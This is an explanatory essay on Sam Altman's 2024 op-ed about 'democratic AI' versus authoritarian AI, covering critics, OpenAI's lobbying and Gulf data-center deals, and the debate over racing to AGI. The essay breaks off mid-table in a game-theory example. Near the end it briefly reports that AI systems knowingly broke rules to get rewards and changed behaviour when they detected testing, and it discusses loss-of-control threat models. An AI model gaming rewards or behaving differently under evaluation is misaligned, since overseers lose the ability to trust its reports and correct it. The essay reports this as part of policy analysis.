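# Critics and defenders of Sam Altman's 2024 op-ed "Who will control the future of AI?"

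## What Altman argued in July 2024

*Who will control the future of AI?* is an opinion article by Sam Altman, chief executive of the American AI company OpenAI, published in The Washington Post on 25 July 2024. Altman wrote that the world must choose between "democratic" AI, led by the United States and its allies, and "authoritarian" AI, led by governments such as China's and Russia's. He urged the US government to act at once so that democratic AI would win. Jason Green-Lowe, head of the Center for AI Policy, which advocates AI safety laws, replied the same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* that Altman's measures were not enough to solve the problem. Others have defended the idea of a democratic lead ever since.

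Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits everyone. It sells access to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write prose or produce computer code. Its best-known product is the chatbot ChatGPT. As Altman explained in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), anyone can use ChatGPT for free or subscribe to a better version, and developers can build the models into their own software through an interface called an API. Six weeks before the op-ed, Altman told staff that the company was on pace for $3.4 billion of revenue a year, about $3.2 billion of it from its own products and services, according to an unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI On Pace For $3.4 Billion in Annual Revenue,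 CEO Says* (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the figures but offered no others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI revenue doubles to $3.4 billion in six months, report says*.

### The argument

Altman did not number his steps, but the case comes apart into them easily enough.

1. The world has two possible futures. In one, the United States and allied nations develop AI and spread its benefits. In the other, nations or movements that do not share their values use AI to secure and extend their own power. "There is no third option."
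2. The United States leads now but could lose its lead, because authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to catch up and overtake it.
3. If they do overtake it, they will keep AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves, force companies to hand over user data, and build new tools for spying on their own citizens or cyberweapons for use against other countries.
4. Democratic AI is ahead because the American political system has empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to research and build.
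5. So a US-led coalition must prevail, and whoever holds the lead has a duty to act on it now.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 1. If step 3 is true, authoritarian leadership would be bad, but the conclusion also requires that an American victory be the only way to avoid it. Altman asserted this without argument. He did not discuss a joint international project, a standoff in which neither side dominates, or a world in which a few companies hold power that no government can check.

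Altman supported step 2 with Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world" and China's stated aim of leading the field by 2030. Both are evidence of ambition but say little about how close either country was, and Altman did not estimate the American lead in months or years. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him about China in May 2025, he said the size of the lead was hard to know but "not a huge amount of time", as Fortune (2025) reported.

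Step 3 is a set of predictions, and Altman cited no case to support any of them. The predictions about surveillance and cyberweapons hardly need one. The prediction about hoarding is weaker, because a government that wants influence abroad has good reason to give useful technology away.

Race framing presents AI development as a contest between countries that one side must win. Altman used it more bluntly in a phone interview with Axios the day before the op-ed appeared, saying that the democratic world, with a small "d", needed "to win here". He acknowledged some activity at the White House and in Congress but did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants". Asked how much the coming presidential election mattered, he said that OpenAI would work with whoever won and that AI was an issue for the country more than for either party.

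### The four proposals

Altman first called for AI companies to work with the government to improve the defenses of networks and data centers, so that hackers could not steal training data or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI kept the weights of its most powerful models within the company and its partner Microsoft. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, pointed out that OpenAI had also recently appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board's safety and security committee. It is doubtful that any of this would stop a determined state, and Altman seemed to know it. In a May webinar, Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), he said he wished he knew how to keep adversaries from stealing OpenAI's work. He could imagine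 people making AI technically safe and then losing much of that gain to a single breach. In the op-ed, he gave a narrower reason for security, which was to keep the coalition ahead.

His second proposal was to build far more data centers and power plants through public-private partnerships, which would create jobs across the country. "Infrastructure is destiny when it comes to AI," he wrote, comparing these facilities to the early fiber-optic and coaxial cables that had put the United States at the center of the digital revolution for decades. The nation would also invest in training researchers and engineers. Altman named no sum and did not say how government and industry would divide the cost. He had been more specific at Brookings, where he said he hoped private industry could pay for most of it. He felt fairly good about the supply of chips, but finding the energy to run them looked "super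 hard right now". He wanted the government to speed up permits and help with supply chains, though he had no objection to public money. He told Axios that state governments also had to do more about power, water, manufacturing and data centers.

Altman next called for what he termed commercial diplomacy, a policy on where American AI technology may go and on what terms. This included export controls, or government limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad. The United States had imposed sweeping controls on chip sales to China in October 2022. Altman asked for clarity about how it would apply such controls, and its foreign investment rules, as other countries built their own data centers. He also wanted rules on which chips, training data and code those data centers could hold, since some code might be too sensitive to leave the United States. His request for clarity is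 odd because strict and loose controls can both be clear, and he did not say which he preferred.

In the rest of this proposal, Altman argued that America's lead and a good supply of open-source models, which developers can download and adapt, would help draw more countries into the coalition. This is slightly at odds with his proposal on security, since an open-source release makes public the weights that the security measures are meant to protect. Presumably Altman meant to protect the strongest models and release weaker ones, but he did not say where to draw the line between them.

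Fourth, he called for new ways for the world to agree on norms for AI, with attention to safety and a role for poorer countries that earlier technologies had left behind. He offered three models. The first, which he mentioned only briefly as something he had talked about before, was an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The second would link the AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, that Britain, Japan and other countries were setting up. It would also create an investment fund that countries could use to expand their own computing capacity if they committed to "democratic AI protocols". The third was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's names and addresses. The US government set it up in 1998, and it later became an independent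 nonprofit with representatives from around the world.

The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear sites to check whether governments are keeping their promises. ICANN works without inspectors because a network that ignores the common addressing system mostly cuts itself off from the rest of the internet. A government with a secret AI project would face no similar loss, so an AI body modeled on ICANN would have little power over the countries that worried Altman most. He left open which model to follow and wrote that the bottom line was that democratic AI had a lead.

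### China and risk in the op-ed

Having ruled out a third option, Altman wrote in his fourth proposal that setting global norms would require the United States to "engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". The two statements can be reconciled, since rivals do negotiate, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties during the Cold War. But rules that bind both sides are different from victory for one side, and a world with such rules looks much like a third option. Altman did not say what the dialogue should cover, what Washington might offer, or whether China would have a seat in any of the new bodies. Eleven weeks earlier, at Brookings, he had gone further than the op-ed's one sentence about dialogue. He thought the Chinese government shared the goal of reducing catastrophic risk, and he wanted both countries to "try really hard" to agree on the highest-level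 safety issues.

His treatment of risk is similarly thin. He wrote that nobody can maximize AI's benefits and minimize its risks unless the democratic vision prevails. The dangers he described all come from people misusing AI or stealing it. He did not discuss loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems. He did ask for a focus on safety in the new global norms, but did not specify which dangers they should address.

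The omission weakens the argument, because loss of control does not obviously depend on which country is ahead. A system that its makers cannot stop is dangerous even if a democratic country builds it. A secure lead might give democratic countries time to be careful, and Altman may have had this in mind, but he did not argue it.

### Altman's earlier positions

Altman knew about the risk. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post from before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that such a system might pursue some goal of its own, need resources that people were using, and wipe them out without malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands.

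In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), Altman called on the US government "and all other governments" to regulate the development of machine intelligence. Regulators would monitor companies' progress and, past a certain point, could require developers to use computers with no outside connection and to have a person step in before each round of self-improvement. He already saw development partly as a race, writing that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". But he dismissed the fear that rules would let another country develop the technology first, because he doubted that a little regulation could undo American companies' huge head start. In the 2024 op-ed, one of his premises was that this head start was fragile.

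In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman published *Governance of superintelligence* with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Citing "the possibility of existential risk", they proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect, audit and safety-test any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict how developers deployed their systems. They suggested that tracking computing power and energy use might make this enforceable.

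They also suggested two ways for leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published that February, had similarly suggested that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. If China took part, either arrangement would be the kind of third option that Altman said in 2024 did not exist. The op-ed keeps the agency as one possible model but drops the inspections, the audits and the limit on the rate of improvement.

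On 30 May 2023 Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed it.

Eleven days later he spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing. He said the stakes for global cooperation had "never been higher", Zheng reported in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*. He said that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, needed the best minds from around the world, and he praised China's researchers. He conceded that great powers "may have their share of differences" but expected them to find ways to cooperate, according to *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) in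 Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. He also wanted uniform guardrails for AGI in every country, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023).

Altman had made parts of the op-ed's argument before, so calling it a conversion would be too simple. In his written Senate testimony of 2023, he promised to help keep the United States in the lead and called it essential to develop AI "with democratic values in mind", while also asking for licensing or registration of the most powerful models. Audience matters too, because the same person will pick different themes when asking Chinese researchers to work on safety than when asking Congress to speed up power plants. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* judged the argument "not new", which seems right about American leadership, and the policy proposals more detailed than before.

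The main danger in Altman's public argument did change. In 2015 and for much of 2023, he warned about the technology itself and proposed rules for everyone who built it. By July 2024, he was warning about a rival government and arguing for staying ahead of it. He was still making this argument in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, two months before he called for an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

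## The charge that the op-ed served OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power and electricity, and in the op-ed its chief executive asked Washington to help build the infrastructure for both. Critics immediately noticed that OpenAI stood to benefit. They also had complaints that had little to do with money, and what Altman wrote doesn't support all of them.

### The first replies

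The angriest reply came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news. He called the op-ed jingoistic and thought Altman was appealing to patriotism to get government investment. He also thought Altman had left out the most likely answer to the question in his title, that AI itself will control the future. A year earlier, Altman had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but the worst outcome he described in the op-ed was the wrong people being in charge. Mowshowitz also complained that Altman had ignored the possibility of countries working together.

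He was right about loss of control and mostly right about cooperation, since Altman gave it only one sentence, about dialogue with China. He found the four proposals reasonable in themselves except for one, which he misread as a plan to turn AI safety institutes into centers for building up AI capabilities. Under the proposal, the money for computing capacity would go to the countries that joined, and the institutes would get no new job. A better, related objection is that a scheme offering computing power as a reward for joining is an awkward place to put people who may have to call a model too dangerous to release.

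Jason Green-Lowe called the safety part of the op-ed "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never ships. In the Center for AI Policy statement, he wrote that Altman wanted no immediate regulation, only investments that would help his business and a vague international body in the distant future. He was right about regulation, since Altman proposed no rule that would bind OpenAI right away, fourteen months after asking the Senate for licensing or registration of the most powerful models. But he was unfair to say Altman wanted only those two things, because Altman also called for cybersecurity and clear export controls, and Green-Lowe had agreed with him on both.

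Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to position AI as a "national champion", an industry so important to American power that the government should subsidize it. He said every emerging technology sector does this. Bade's description fits the op-ed. Altman called AI the possible foundation of a new industrial base and asked for partnerships that would equip American companies with computing power, though he never used the word "subsidize". The description leaves open whether Altman was right about AI's importance, and some industries do matter to national power.

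Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, noted that Altman did not mention how AI's electricity use would affect the climate. She also found it ironic that he worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies when, in her view, companies like OpenAI had stolen it from the people who created it. Altman did call for power plants without mentioning emissions, and he listed training data as valuable intellectual property without discussing who had made it. Whether training on other people's work is theft is legally disputed, and OpenAI soon asked the government to take its side.

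### Who would gain

The proposals differ a good deal in what they would do for OpenAI.

| Proposal | Benefit to OpenAI | Cost or drawback for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| More data centers and power plants | Large and direct: more computing power to train models and serve customers | Little, unless the government attaches conditions |
| Joint work on cybersecurity | Direct: better protection for its model weights and data | Stronger security costs money and slows work |
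| Training researchers and engineers | A larger pool to hire from | Competitors hire from the same pool |
| Clear export and investment rules | Easier planning for projects abroad | Strict rules would close some markets |
| Open-source models for partner countries | Indirect: more developers use American technology | Free models compete with those it sells |
| A fund for partner countries' computing capacity | Possible new places to run its models | Rivals could benefit just as much |
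| A global safety body and dialogue with China | None that is obvious | Either could lead to rules that bind OpenAI |

Altman went into the most detail on the parts of the op-ed that would help OpenAI and the least on the parts that might restrain it. That is decent evidence of a commercial motive, but a motive does not make his argument false, just as a builder who would profit from new houses may well be right that a town needs them.

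A writer's motive matters more when readers have to take his word for a claim. What authoritarian governments will do with advanced AI is much harder for readers to judge than whether the United States needs more power plants. Altman offered predictions about those governments without evidence, so his record on such claims is relevant.

### The 2017 pitch

Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, discussed a 16,000-word investigation of Altman that Farrow and Marantz had just published in The New Yorker. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, summarized its findings on Altman's claims about China. In 2017 Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI urgently needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up.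 When officials asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He made similar claims in several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. The officials investigated and found no sign of such a project, and one of them later called the story a sales pitch.

This is the most damaging evidence about motive, but "sales pitch" is one official's opinion, and the account appeared nine years after the meetings. Altman also had some public grounds for worry, because China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. But announcing that ambition is very different from running a secret crash program. According to Kanchwala, there was also a proposal at OpenAI to have countries such as China and Russia bid against each other for its technology, which is hard to reconcile with alarm about a Chinese Manhattan Project.

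In the op-ed, Altman cited a goal that China has published. He did not repeat the 2017 claim. The episode is a good reason to distrust him about what China is doing in secret, but it has little bearing on the parts of his case that rest on public facts.

### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

By October 2024, the Center for AI Policy was making a broader accusation. It argued in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* that OpenAI had won allies in Congress by asking for safety rules and then switched to asking for public subsidies. The title is hardly neutral, but OpenAI's own documents from the following spring support much of the charge.

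The Trump administration had invited ideas for a national AI Action Plan, and OpenAI sent a 15-page response on 13 March 2025 under the name of Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Lehane (2025) wrote that the plan could ensure that American-led AI "built on democratic principles" prevailed over the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian AI. OpenAI made requests in five areas and cited China as a reason in each.

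OpenAI wanted preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. Companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the government would get relief from state rules on the security of advanced models and some protection from liability. Lehane pointed to 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year. He argued that state laws helped China because they were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

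OpenAI wanted to keep training its models on copyrighted works under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers have unlimited data and American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Publishers and authors were suing OpenAI over this practice at the time.

OpenAI's infrastructure requests went well beyond the op-ed. The company supported tax credits, loans, a sovereign wealth fund and government promises to buy computing power. It also proposed faster construction of power lines and natural gas pipelines, and a possible national security waiver from environmental review for new energy projects, such as solar arrays and nuclear reactors. Lehane argued that if Washington moved too slowly, investors' money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. In separate proposals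 that June, OpenAI (2025) noted that China had approved ten new nuclear reactors in the previous year.

OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to adopt AI faster, because China had ambitious targets for government and military use. Approval of cloud software for federal use took 12 to 18 months, and Lehane suggested a faster route for tools that met certain criteria. These could include incorporation in the United States and a model among the top 20 on a recognized test, both of which suited OpenAI.

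OpenAI wanted export controls to keep China under strict limits while more countries joined the top tier of buyers, with no cap on the computing power they could buy. China is directly relevant to that proposal. It is plausibly relevant to copyright too, because a developer that ignores American copyright law gains an advantage over one that obeys it. It has little bearing on software approvals. Whether an agency should wait 18 months for a chatbot depends on that agency, and the answer would be much the same if China had no AI industry.

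Lehane also left out the op-ed's two most cooperative ideas, dialogue with China and new global norms focused on safety. He instead wanted the government to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" safety and security policies. OpenAI dropped both ideas when it had a formal chance to press for them, though a company writing to an administration that had declared American dominance its goal would naturally stress some themes over others.

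Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) reported that Google, like OpenAI, favored lighter regulation and warned that copyright and privacy laws could hinder access to training data.

### Wright's test

The writer Robert Wright suspected that AI companies played up the Chinese threat as a lobbying tactic. If so, he reasoned, the companies that stressed China most should also ask the government for the most help. In *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT* (Wright, 2025), he described giving ChatGPT the Action Plan submissions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Of the three, ChatGPT ranked OpenAI first both in how much it emphasized beating China and in how much it sought subsidies or loose regulation.

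The result came from OpenAI's own product, and Wright called it only a preliminary test. It shows very little, because with three companies, two unrelated rankings would have the same company on top a third of the time by chance and would match in all three places a sixth of the time. Wright admitted that the second places seemed at first to count against his hypothesis. He argued that they confirmed it, because he had long thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more sincere about China than Altman was. He may be right about the two men, but if a mismatch supports the hypothesis as well as a match does, the test could not have counted against it.

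Relying on a single model is another problem. ChatGPT assessed both qualities in one reading of each submission, and OpenAI had combined them. For example, a sentence claiming that state laws help China counts as both emphasis on China and a request for looser rules. A different model or a differently worded question might have produced another order.

Even a strong correlation across many companies would not settle the matter, because sincere fear of China would also produce one. An executive who truly believed China was about to overtake the United States would talk about China constantly and ask for a lot of help. A better test would include organizations with no product to sell, such as the think tanks, civil society groups and business associations that Just Security listed as answering the same call. If groups with nothing to gain stressed China as much as OpenAI did, Wright's explanation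 would be much weaker.

### The Senate and the wider lobby

The day after Wright's article appeared, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he said that an American-led version of AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one, and repeated the op-ed's line that infrastructure is destiny. He also promoted Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI data centers in the United States.

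Altman had changed his mind on AI regulation. *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that he said requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". He thought AI standards from the country's standards agency could help but were not necessary, and he favored "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In 2023 he had asked senators for the opposite. He may have changed his mind for honest reasons, and he did say in the same written statement that AGI had to be safe to reach its potential. But the change favored OpenAI's interests, as the Center for AI Policy had said in October.

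One of Altman's promises at the hearing counts against the charge. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to open source very capable models, and in August 2025 the company released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone could download and run without paying it. The op-ed had said that such models would strengthen the coalition, so OpenAI was following its own recommendation at some cost to its sales. That cost was probably modest, since the company kept its strongest models closed. By then, free Chinese models from developers such as DeepSeek had also given it a commercial reason to offer an alternative.

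Other technology companies and investors also invoked competition with China. In May 2026 Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dated American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017, the year of Altman's reported pitch to intelligence officials. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that it said would help China. Altman gave $1 million to President Trump's inauguration fund. Transformer counted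 more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's March 2025 submission.

Framing AI as a race with China has been useful to companies fighting regulation, but businesses have also drawn opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic wants tight controls on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology widely. Each recommendation suits the company that makes it. At least one company may have chosen its policy before its argument, or both may be sincere and disagree. Transformer accepts that some advocates are true believers. It also disclosed that its own main funder had once given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. If having an interest were enough to discredit an argument, those ties would count against Transformer too, so it is fairer to check the claims in both cases.

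Organizations with no AI model to sell have also reached part of Altman's conclusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argued in June that no single democracy could build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition could better ensure democratic control of the technology. Its financial model gives less support to OpenAI's requests for public money. Most of the cost of a data center is computing equipment, which sells for about the same price everywhere, so a subsidy has to be very large to have much effect on where companies build.

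### Whose democracy?

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program to help governments build data centers and offer their citizens a customized ChatGPT. The aim was to spread democratic AI, which OpenAI defined as AI that protects democratic principles such as people's freedom to choose how they use AI, free competition and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control" (OpenAI, 2025).

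The United Arab Emirates was the first partner in the program, which OpenAI described as "rooted in democratic values". OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that it and its partners would build a one-gigawatt data center cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due to open in 2026. Under the deal, the UAE would invest in Stargate's sites in the United States, and ChatGPT would become available across the Emirates.

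The UAE is not a democracy. According to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), seven hereditary rulers hold final authority over all branches of government, and the country bans political parties. Freedom House gives it 5 of 40 points for political rights and 13 of 60 for civil liberties. In a separate assessment of internet freedom, Freedom House found that courts had given human rights defenders long prison sentences for what they wrote online, and that the government surveilled ordinary users. In the op-ed, Altman included surveillance of citizens among his fears about authoritarian AI.

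So "democratic" describes the supplier, or at best the conditions the supplier attaches, and cannot describe the partner government. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to this in The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"*. She said that human rights belong to people, and that a company that provides AI to a government that denies those rights may help it tighten control. The same article reported that executives on the project planned to leave "culturally or religiously sensitive" material out of Arabic training data. That could mean ordinary courtesy or censorship, depending on who decides what is sensitive.

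The case for the deal is serious. The Middle East Institute argued that if Washington turned away Gulf states that preferred American technology, China would quickly fill the gap. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, conceded that these partnerships "are not with democracies" but held that they could still carry democratic values abroad if the builders included transparency and accountability in the systems. That argument depends largely on the condition being met. Building the center in Abu Dhabi also raises a security problem of the kind Altman had warned about. Senator Chuck Schumer said it was unclear how the Emiratis and Saudis would keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, G42, the Emirati company leading the project, had owned stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. TechSpot's *Sam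 Altman defends Trump's AI chip deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia* reported that Altman called critics of the Gulf chip deals naive.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was more careful. In WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*, he argued that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. He called this a bet that engagement works better than containment, and said that such bets had sometimes failed. His position is respectable, but it does not fit the choice Altman set out in 2024, because an authoritarian state running American AI supplied by OpenAI looks a lot like a third option.

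## The dispute over a democratic lead and safety cooperation, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's interests help explain why Altman wanted an American lead, but they do not show whether the lead is a good idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, made a fuller argument for it in October 2024, though he was defending his own related strategy rather than Altman's op-ed.

### The case for a lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", which Transformer traced to a draft from the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority". It would also share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until its isolated adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain. Amodei thought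 this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

He returned to the subject in January 2025 with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his claims that democracies needed better models than China's to prevail and that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The reasoning is that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI would also improve it fastest, so a lead of a few months could keep growing.

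One reason to prefer a democratic lead to parity is that AI could make repression easier. A dictator today depends on police, censors and informers, who can refuse orders, and AI could replace many of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but calls the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable. But a government can spy on its own citizens with less advanced AI, so an American lead would do much more for people outside China than for people inside it.

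A lead might also allow more time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a country with a "healthy lead" could give up part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to work on alignment. A country only two weeks ahead would not have time to do this. Alignment research may also require advanced models, because methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones.

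Aschenbrenner thought that strength would make agreements easier too. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in exchange for rules on safety and nonproliferation. He expected China to accept because it would have no better choice.

Finally, a lead, unlike a safety agreement, does not depend on a rival keeping its word. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control is rare largely because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also tend to expose military secrets. AI makes this problem worse because hospitals and armies can use the same model.

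This is a much better case than the op-ed's because it explains how a lead could reduce the danger from AI itself. It depends on the leader slowing down when necessary.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, whose MIT research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, attacked the entente strategy the same month. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) reasoned that if the West pursued the strategy, China almost certainly would too, and both would cut corners on safety. He thought developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He called the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line, unlike an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser.

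Tegmark wanted countries to develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give regulators a numerical estimate of the risk, as makers of jet engines do. He expected the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and to coordinate later.

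His argument fails if AGI turns out to be controllable. He based his pessimism on his knowledge of the field and the lack of any published plan for controlling AGI. These are good reasons to worry, but they don't establish how likely AGI is to be uncontrollable. A defender can also argue that Western restraint would make no difference. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing often believe China would race whatever the United States did. National standards adopted out of self-interest will stop only a government that already believes AGI is dangerous.

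One commenter on Tegmark's essay said the central disagreement is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule, which seems right. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could escape control, so they differ from Tegmark mainly on how likely this is and how bad the alternative would be.

### The racers' own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, listed Altman's op-ed among the arguments for a US-led project to build superintelligence. They granted, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a military advantage that even nuclear weapons could not offset, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

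On those premises, they argued, a race threatens the country that runs it in three ways.

1. An American project would look like a mortal threat to China, which would have reason to sabotage or attack it before it was finished. If spies can steal the work, the American lead disappears. If they cannot, an attack becomes more tempting.
2. Only extremely fast progress would give one country such an advantage, since slower progress would let others keep up. Fast progress also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system.
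3. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat every foreign army could also overpower courts, legislatures and voters at home. Winning might therefore end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

The argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who holds both premises. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual advantages. Katzke and Futerman concede that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Much of what Altman asked for, such as power plants and clear export rules, would fit that milder aim, though his claim that there was no third option fits it less well.

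The first threat is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centers that seem harmless, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such disbelief might prevent a war, but it would also leave leaders with little reason to sign a treaty against superintelligence.

### How much would winning be worth?

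In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite a TIME interview for Altman's claim that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. They argue that racing is against a country's own interests even if its rivals are authoritarian.

Part of their case is that racing leaves less time for safety research. If it makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they know less about safety at every level of capability. Much of this research also consists of tests for dangerous behavior, which are of little use if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails. Other dangers, such as misuse by whoever controls AGI or a war to prevent a rival from getting it, require laws and treaties as well as research. Faster AI does little to speed up those laws and treaties.

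Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. This might take a lead of 15 capability levels rather than one, and a rival could close the gap by stealing model weights. On a five-level security scale, they put AI companies at level two or three, well short of what would stop a determined state. An article in Lawfare similarly argued that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly. *Winning arms races* asks what the United States would do after reaching AGI a year or two before other countries, which would then know it was possible and rush to build their own.

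A defender can answer that better security, which Altman also wanted, would preserve the lead. Even a modest lead might leave some room for caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, but many advocates of racing think they are in that situation.

In October 2026 both men, now writing with Matthew Rendall, set out three risks of a race: the United States could lose, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. The first is the weakest objection, because the chance of losing is no reason to stay out of a race that a rival will run anyway, although it is a good reason not to start one.

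Their reply to Aschenbrenner is stronger. A lead gives time for safety only if the leader wants to use it that way, and they found that the Trump administration had shown little concern for alignment. They also had evidence that Tegmark did not have in 2024. By 2026, AI systems had knowingly broken rules to get rewards, and leading models could often tell when they were being tested and sometimes changed their behavior. Both facts make it harder for a developer to be confident that superintelligence would stay under control, though neither proves that it would escape.

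Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research even without a wider agreement, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A supporter of the entente strategy could agree to share safety research. But some methods for making AI follow instructions also make it more useful, including to an army.

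### A worked example

Katzke and Futerman describe the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Advocates of racing often picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The risk of losing control of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

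Countries A and B each decide whether to race or hold back. Suppose that dominating the other country is worth 10, being dominated is worth 0, and mutual restraint is worth 6 to each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Loss of control subtracts 20 from each country's payoff, and its probability is the same whether one country races or both do. These numbers are illustrative. The table gives the average payoff to A, then to B.

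| Choices | 4% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
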